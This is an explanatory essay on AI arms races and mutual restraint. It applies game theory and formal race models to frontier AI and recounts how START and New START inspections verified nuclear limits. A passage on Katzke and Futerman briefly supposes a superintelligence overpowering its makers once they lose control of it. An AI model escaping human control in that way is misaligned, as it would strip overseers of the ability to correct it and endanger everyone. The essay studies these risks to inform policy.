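# AI arms races and mutual restraint: monitoring, robot control and global risk

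## Arms races, the prisoner's dilemma and the conditions for cooperation

An arms race is a contest in which rivals each build up a capability because the others do, so that none ends up more secure. Standard examples are battleships before the First World War and nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Governments and companies now compete in a similar way over robots and frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Many say they cannot slow down because their rivals will not. The alternative is mutual restraint, in which rivals hold back from a capability, each on condition that the others do.

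Fear of falling behind sometimes forces all rivals to race, but far from always. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish these cases.

### Three games

Two rivals, A and B, each decide once whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation (restraint) to joint defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the puzzle in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which hoped to apply game theory to nuclear strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes the name to Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners who each gain by confessing. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

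| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases and B reasons the same way, so they both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation) for racing alone, R (reward) for joint restraint, P (punishment) for joint racing and S (sucker) for restraint alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

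Officials reasoned this way long before game theorists described the prisoner's dilemma. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) reproduces a 1903 British army memo by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. He reasoned that Britain would gain an advantage if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the railways would cancel each other out at great expense. Nicholson therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

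Swapping the two highest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
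| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, each side's best reply is to copy the other. Neither gains by racing if the other holds back, but both may still race because restraining alone gives the worst payoff. If A puts the chance that B restrains at q, restraint is worth 5q to A and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is the better choice once q exceeds one third. Other payoffs can require much more confidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, where a rabbit is worth 3 whatever the partner does and a share of the stag is worth 4, a hunter needs to be 75 percent sure that the partner will hunt the stag. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to an AI pact, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

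Chicken comes from swapping the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that joint racing is the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side's best reply is now the opposite of what the other side does. If its rival is certain to race, a side does better to give way, so each side gains by looking certain to race. Jervis points out that the prospect of a very damaging breakdown can push a dispute into this form, so a more frightening race does not automatically lead to more cooperation and may just reward the side that bluffs better.

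Researchers disagree about which of these games AI competition resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon see a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues for the stag hunt. Of the three games, the prisoner's dilemma makes restraint hardest, because in a single round each side does best by defecting, whether it trusts or fears the other. It is therefore the one to examine for conditions that would make cooperation possible.

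### Why repetition helps

Rivals seldom meet only once. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma period after period. Each shows restraint until the other races, and from then on always races. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight each puts on the next period compared with the present one. It can stand for patience or for the chance that the contest goes on for another period, and the algebra is the same in both cases.

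Restraint for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Racing now brings 5 at once and then 1 in every later period, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The general condition is *d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where the numerator is the extra gain from cheating and the denominator is the difference in payoff between a successful cheat and an open race. The threat to race after being cheated is believable because racing is each side's best reply to a rival that races. It would stop being believable if the race became so dangerous that the betrayed side preferred not to race, as in the game of chicken.

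The reward for defecting alone could be much higher, say 20 instead of 5, if it brought a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The threshold would then rise to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89, and some rivals who would comfortably have cooperated when the reward was 5 would defect. Even 0.89 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the loser can still punish the defector in the next period, and a truly decisive advantage would prevent that. If the winner went on collecting 20 in every later period, no value of *d* would be high enough to sustain cooperation.

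Repeated interaction supports cooperation when no single breach is enough to win outright. One way to meet this condition is to break a large transaction into a series of smaller ones, as Jervis recommends. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before risking more, and has little to gain from cheating at any one step.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If A expects B to race in every period whatever happens, A should race in every period too, and both can get stuck racing. The economist Li Gan (2026) finds the same in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models an agreement to pause frontier AI. Even when monitoring is good enough to support the pause, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. A treaty or some other means is therefore needed to make each side expect restraint from the other.

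### How long cheating can go unseen

The calculation so far assumed that B notices a breach within one period. Real agreements depend on monitoring, which means collecting information on what a party is doing through inspection, sensors, records or intelligence. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. Both guard against breakout, a party's secret or sudden break from an agreement to gain a lead.

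Suppose a breakout goes unseen for *k* periods. The cheat collects T in each of them, and only then does the race begin. Cheating is now worth T(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) for the hidden stretch plus *d*ᵏP/(1 − *d*) for everything after it. Comparing the sum with R/(1 − *d*), the value of restraint, leaves a compact condition:

*d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, then 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, so cooperation survives a delay of six periods but not seven, even though the rivals' motives are the same in both cases. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives an equivalent threshold for two firms that keep prices high by mutual understanding and can react to a price cut only after a lag.

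The delay that an agreement can tolerate shrinks fast as the prize grows:

| Payoff for defecting alone (T) | Lowest *d* if detection takes one period | Longest tolerable delay at *d* = 0.9 | Longest tolerable delay at *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 13 periods |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 periods | 4 periods |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 period | 2 periods |

Faster monitoring can therefore offset a large temptation to cheat, up to a point. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of compliance checks built into AI chips, argues that if verification runs in near real time, a cheater has to complete any decisive action almost immediately. The study judges whether an agreement is stable by how little the first defector gains.

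Even perfect detection deters a breach only if it leaves enough time to respond. A 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to limit American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, treated collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Gan builds on that distinction. The time to detect a breakout and the time to act on it must together fit inside the response window, the time a party has to act after a rival's breakout before the rival's gain becomes decisive.

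The accuracy of monitoring matters as well. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market where a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival has undercut it or customers have stayed away. If the firm never retaliates, its rival can cheat and blame low demand, but if it always retaliates, the two fight price wars even when neither has cheated. In their model, price wars of limited length can sustain cooperation, but cooperation becomes impossible once customers stay away in more than half of all periods. An arms agreement with frequent false alarms has the same problem, and a resumed arms race is a much harsher punishment than a price war.

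### The security dilemma

States often arm only to be safe, though the discussion so far has treated racing as an attempt to get ahead. In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect British shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. German leaders, however, saw their colonies and trade as vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

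Misreading a rival's motives makes an arms race worse. During hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Anyone who reasons this way takes a rival's fear as proof of bad intentions and overlooks the possibility that the rival is arming because it is afraid.

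Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else, so efforts to ease it should focus on reducing vulnerability. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed the United States had enough of a margin to let the Soviet Union move first, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would be close to catastrophic. In effect, they disagreed about the response window. By the same logic, some American analysts concluded around 1960 that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to strike early.

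A government that sees the security dilemma everywhere may treat an aggressor as a state acting out of fear. Jervis gives Britain's policy towards Hitler as the example. Inspection can expose a hidden build-up, but it cannot guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful.

### Many players, unequal players and a last round

Cooperation is harder to sustain with more rivals. Ivaldi and colleagues show that *n* identical firms sharing a market can sustain collusion only if each gives next period's profit at least 1 − 1/*n* of the weight it gives today's: 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks as the group grows, but what it can earn by undercutting the others does not. Trust is also harder in a larger group. If a stag hunt needs nine other parties to hold back, and each does so independently with a probability of 0.9, the chance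 that all nine do is only about 39 percent.

Inequality has mixed effects on cooperation. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, a firm with lower costs gains more from breaking a price agreement and has less to fear from the punishment, so it needs an incentive to comply, usually a larger share. In Gan's model, the weaker party can be the more tempted to cheat, because a country that expects to do badly in an open race also expects less from a truce that preserves its inferior position. Equality doesn't solve the problem, because near-equals have less time to react. In an illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind, starting with less compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI), needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused. With equal compute it needs 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The direction of these effects is more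 certain than their size.

Cooperation can unravel when both sides know which round is the last. In that round, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both race. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In practice, people playing long games of fixed length tend to cooperate until the last few rounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Still, the problem applies with some force to AI. If rivals believe that the first to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, will win for good, they believe in a last round. Cooperation can unravel even if they do not know when that round will come, as long as both can foresee a time when another round will be too unlikely for restraint to be worthwhile.

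### What states, companies and robots add

No higher authority can enforce a bargain between states, and a government cannot bind its successors. States also have secrets to protect, and Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten security. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a site is harmless may also learn how to attack it.

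Companies do operate under governments that could enforce limits, but those governments usually forbid rivals to coordinate. Ivaldi and colleagues wrote for the European Commission's competition department, which saw cooperation between firms as a harm to prevent. Their findings on innovation are discouraging for restraint among AI developers. If in each period there is a one-in-five chance that one of two firms makes a breakthrough that drives the other out, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.625, because neither firm can be sure of surviving to benefit from continued cooperation. The entry of new firms weakens cooperation further.

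It is hard to verify what robots will be used for. A general-purpose robot, a mobile machine such as a humanoid that can do many kinds of physical work, may load lorries one month and carry ammunition the next. Inspectors can count the machines, but they cannot tell from the count what new software would make them do, and a software update could leave very little warning of a breakout. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, also change the payoffs. Jervis lists the domestic strain of mobilising men among the reasons leaders hesitate before a war. A state that could send machines instead would feel less of that strain and would have less to lose if restraint broke down.

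## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma? What the formal models say

Building a very powerful AI system might endanger the country that builds it, whereas building a battleship rarely does. Formal models of AI competition differ mainly in how they treat this danger. In some, competitors can trade safety for speed. Others are used to work out whether the danger is great enough to make competitors stop.

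### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* = 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* = 1.

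Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and A leads B by *L*. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. B would then succeed with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *L* to B. Letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, which is A's chance of success multiplied by what B gets from it. B overtakes if

*s* − *L* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

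A therefore sets its safety at *L*/*e*, or at 1 if *L*/*e* is larger than that. This is the highest level at which it still wins the race, so choosing less safety would only add risk. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 percent. A wins in both cases and would also win if both teams took every precaution, so the rivalry increases the danger without changing the winner.

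Armstrong and colleagues then average over capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
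| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, danger rises because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each added team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less reason to care how safe their own AI would be.

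More surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, while a team that doesn't know its own strength has less reason to. If all capabilities are public, a strong leader also has to gamble whenever another strong team is close behind. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that gambles is then unlikely to beat all the others.

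The model's results depend largely on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that no team regards a disaster as worse than total defeat. The second assumption excludes governments that would rather lose than risk human extinction.

### Luck, secrecy and technology sharing

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the first of these assumptions. Two states face the same trade-off between safety and performance, but the one that is behind can get lucky. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

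exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. Cutting corners buys more in a decisive race, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are level cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. They recall that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Monitoring reveals capabilities as well as compliance, so a government designing an inspection scheme has reason to consider which effect it would have. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect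 the risk. They find that the more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side leaves some of the safety work to the other.

A race can be more dangerous when one state is a little behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. One that is a little behind and fears its rival intensely may gamble on deploying, and the risk then falls if it catches up. Safety research can also increase the risk by tempting states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone.

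Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, also a draft, explain why paying a laggard to stay out of the race often fails. A laggard that receives one large payment can keep the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard can foresee this. In their model, the leader instead shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply.

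When the prize for coming first is high, Stafford and Trager find that the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to get a deal. Their model also requires the laggard to accept a lasting restriction. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be ready to use threats instead of the gifts that Stafford and Trager would use.

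### Adding a chance of catastrophe

None of these models says at what level of danger a prisoner's dilemma stops being one. A small example can. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for joint restraint, 5 for racing alone, 1 each for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability *r* of a catastrophe worth −20 to both sides. Joint restraint is still worth 3, but racing alone is worth

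5(1 − *r*) − 20*r* = 5 − 25*r*,

which falls below 3 once *r* exceeds 8 percent. Above that point, the game is a stag hunt. If a catastrophe costs *D*, the threshold is (T − R)/(T + *D*), with T for racing alone and R for joint restraint as before.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Joint racing | Restraint alone | Game | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
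| 0% | 5 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 5% | 3.75 | −0.05 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 10% | 2.5 | −1.1 | −2 | Stag hunt | 64% |
| 15% | 1.25 | −2.15 | −3 | Stag hunt | 33% |
| 20% | 0 | −3.2 | −4 | Stag hunt | 21% |

Crossing the threshold achieves little by itself, because at a 9 percent risk each side would still need to be 78 percent sure of the other's restraint. The required confidence falls as the risk grows.

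Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of danger in the table because a second racer adds no risk. If B is already racing, A faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two, joint racing is the worst outcome for both sides, and the game becomes chicken. If the chance is 10 percent with one racer and 30 percent with two, each side does better to hold back whatever the other does.

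### RAND's dilemma and the Manhattan Trap

The RAND model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon has the same structure as the table, despite the words "prisoner's dilemma" in its title. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country gets there first. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to *x*. Any acceleration, by either country, costs both of them *c*. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma if

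(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, if *c* is the larger side. The left-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating against a cautious rival. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and *x* is 0.25, accelerating gains 2. A shared cost of 1 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 3 takes them out of it.

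In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries gain more when they all progress steadily than when they all race. This suggests that governments can reach an agreement more easily while AGI still looks distant, although they also feel the least need for one then.

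Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would not be a prisoner's dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises held by those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed and care above all about survival. They argue that both premises make racing more dangerous. A rival that foresees defeat has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could overpower every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to gain that advantage would leave little time to develop ways to control it. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overturn their own country's democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites their work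 and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and a state should cooperate if it is at least 11 percent sure that its rival will too. They therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect. The threshold is this low, however, because mutual cooperation is worth much more than racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 and joint racing 5, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each state would need to be 83 percent sure.

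The argument shows convincingly that the prize and the danger grow together, but not which grows faster, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. In their own example, the choice depends heavily on the rival. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, a government that cares only about national survival will build it. The danger to democracy also falls more on citizens than on rulers, and a leader who expected to control the system might count concentrated power as a benefit.

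Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In his model, a race is already under way and each player chooses when to deploy. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit both players equally. Because a player would suffer the same catastrophe whether it deployed first or was beaten, the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between the two. Rational players then deploy even when they expect a net loss, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, and smaller disasters along the way do not stop the race because the prize remains.

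The same cancellation occurs in RAND's payoffs, although Tan presents it as a contrast with RAND. If the rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* either way, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. The two analyses differ in their starting point, because Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries would begin a race, while Tan takes the opponent's acceleration as given. He shows that fear alone will not end a race, which leaves open whether an agreement could. One of his own remedies is a binding promise to share the prize, which would make coming second less disastrous. The other is to make whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, which suits companies better than superpowers because superpowers answer to no common court.

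### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven researchers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Racing increases a state's chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, so the winner takes all when *W* = 1. Both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be greater than 1. The uncertainty of the technology is represented by σ. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

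Their formulas give two thresholds for each state. Above the lower one, it will pause if its rival does. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Conditions | *C* at which each joins a pause | *C* at which each pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
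| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in a stag hunt between the two thresholds. A joint pause is stable even in the least favourable row once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and anyone who takes extinction seriously would consider it far worse than that.

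When the states are unequal, one may race while the other pauses. If one state leads by 0.2, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, both race when *C* is below 0.7 and both pause when it is above 1.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader can be careful because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard's best hope is to exploit that care.

In this model, though, a pause means that the states take every precaution, and then one of them builds superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. A pause looks less attractive if some danger remains afterward, or if it never ends and nobody gets the benefits. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know *C*, and they leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

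### Governments that disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way. The outcome can change if they don't. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the threshold is 8 percent, A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent and B at 5 percent. A would hold back if B did. But B values racing alone at 3.75 and joint restraint at 3, so in a single round it races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because it values joint racing at −2.15 and restraint alone at −3.

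Two governments may end up racing even if they agree about the danger. For example, both might believe there is a 15 percent chance of disaster, but each might think it only 25 percent likely that the other is equally worried. Each needs to be 33 percent confident of that to hold back, so both race because each wrongly thinks the other is probably less worried. For both to hold back, each government must therefore be alarmed itself and confident enough that the other is too.

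Persuading a rival is difficult because a government planning to race would also want to frighten its rival into stopping. B has reason to discount A's warnings if A gives up nothing by making them. Evidence that B's own scientists can reproduce would be more convincing, as would restraint that B can observe and that requires A to give something up. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a warning would at least make the two sides less likely to interpret the same event differently.

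### "Winner takes all, so nobody can stop"

The popular case for racing is that winning would be enormously valuable and losing would be intolerable. These two claims affect the game differently. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 20 moves the threshold for a stag hunt from 8 percent to 42.5 percent, so a larger prize can put rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the loss from a catastrophe also rises from 20 to 200, the threshold drops back to about 8 percent.

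Critics on the forum LessWrong reply that how bad losing would be does not affect the threshold. They are right, because the formula does not include the payoff for restraint alone. If not racing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make the game a stag hunt. But how bad losing would be does affect how much trust each side needs. At that 10 percent chance, restraint required 64 percent confidence in the rival, and this rises to 95 percent if restraint alone is worth −10 instead of 0 before the catastrophe is counted. Someone who fears losing can therefore agree that the game is a stag hunt and still refuse to stop without very good verification.

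In the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that expects the other to comply. Their case therefore depends heavily on the claim in their companion piece, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

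### What leaders believe

The models assume that leaders hold definite views about both the prize and the danger. Public statements about the prize do not show that leaders expect a decisive advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and Stafford and Trager quote an American commission's conclusion that the United States "must win". But Katzke and Futerman observed in 2024 that the dominant aim in Washington was a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. A government with that aim has less to gain from racing than the models assume.

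Leaders increasingly acknowledge the danger. Roussel and colleagues point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and to the government safety institutes founded since. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. None of this evidence gives a probability, though, and the result in the example above depends on whether the probability is 5 or 15 percent.

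Leaders also may not have the same payoffs as their countries. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe companies that profit from deploying AI agents nobody has properly checked, while society bears the risk. A head of government facing an election may likewise care more about growth this year than about a catastrophe later.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a government may race either because it thinks the danger is small or because it thinks the danger is large but expects its rival to race anyway. These two governments would respond differently to a credible offer of verified restraint. In a single round, the unworried government would still want to cheat, while the worried one would mainly want proof that the other side was not cheating.

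## Nuclear and biological arms control: restraint with and without inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union spent twenty years working out how to show each other that they were not hiding nuclear missiles. In 1972, the year of their first missile limits, they signed a ban on biological weapons that gave them no way to check on each other. Both countries largely kept to the limits on long-range missiles while they were in force, but the Soviet Union broke the biological ban on an enormous scale.

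### From silos to warheads

The first limits came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). SALT I froze each side's launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines, at roughly the number it had built or was building. Neither side let inspectors in. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, each relied on its own intelligence, much of it from satellites. Silos take a long time to dig and never move, so satellites could count them well, but satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides fitted more and more of their missiles with several warheads each, so the number of warheads climbed while the number of launchers stayed within the agreement.

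| Agreement | Limits on each side | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers frozen at roughly existing numbers | Satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and other intelligence |
| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, up to 28 short-notice inspections a year, monitors outside missile factories |
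| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, 1,550 deployed warheads | Satellites, data exchange, up to 18 short-notice inspections a year |

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, regardless of how many were on it. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this gave a maximum, which could be higher than the actual number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, but it still counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

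The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout. New START did not limit spare missiles, but a spare missile cannot be fired without a launcher. A side that stockpiled missiles could therefore add only a few to its force at short notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

Each side also gave the other a database listing the locations and serial numbers of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and updated it when any of them moved between declared sites. Each side gave at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. These declarations made the satellites more useful, because a missile seen at a location not on the list was evidence of cheating, whatever its stated purpose.

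### How an inspector checked a number

New START allowed each side ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites such as storage and repair facilities. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure in detail, down to the inspectors' civilian clothes. Suppose Russia declared three warheads on a missile in a silo, and American inspectors wanted to check the number.

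1. The team landed at an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the base it wanted to see. The hosts then had to restrict movements there.
2. At the base, the hosts told the team how many warheads each missile carried. Only then did the team choose one missile, so the hosts had to commit themselves to a number for every missile before they knew which one the team would examine.
3. The hosts took the team to the silo and confirmed its position with a satellite-navigation receiver. The inspectors had already tested the receiver at two known points and sealed it in a container. Its reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (about 370 metres from north to south), which made it hard to substitute another silo.
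4. The hosts showed the team the front of the missile. They could put covers over the reentry vehicles, the casings that each hold one warhead, but the covers had to leave the number plain. The team counted them and compared the result with the three that Russia had declared.
5. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not a warhead, they could prove it with a neutron detector that the inspectors had examined beforehand.
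6. The inspectors wrote a report. Slides published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show the American and Russian team chiefs signing one together.

The inspectors monitored and left verification to their governments. If the receiver gave the wrong position, for example, the team noted it in the report and carried on.

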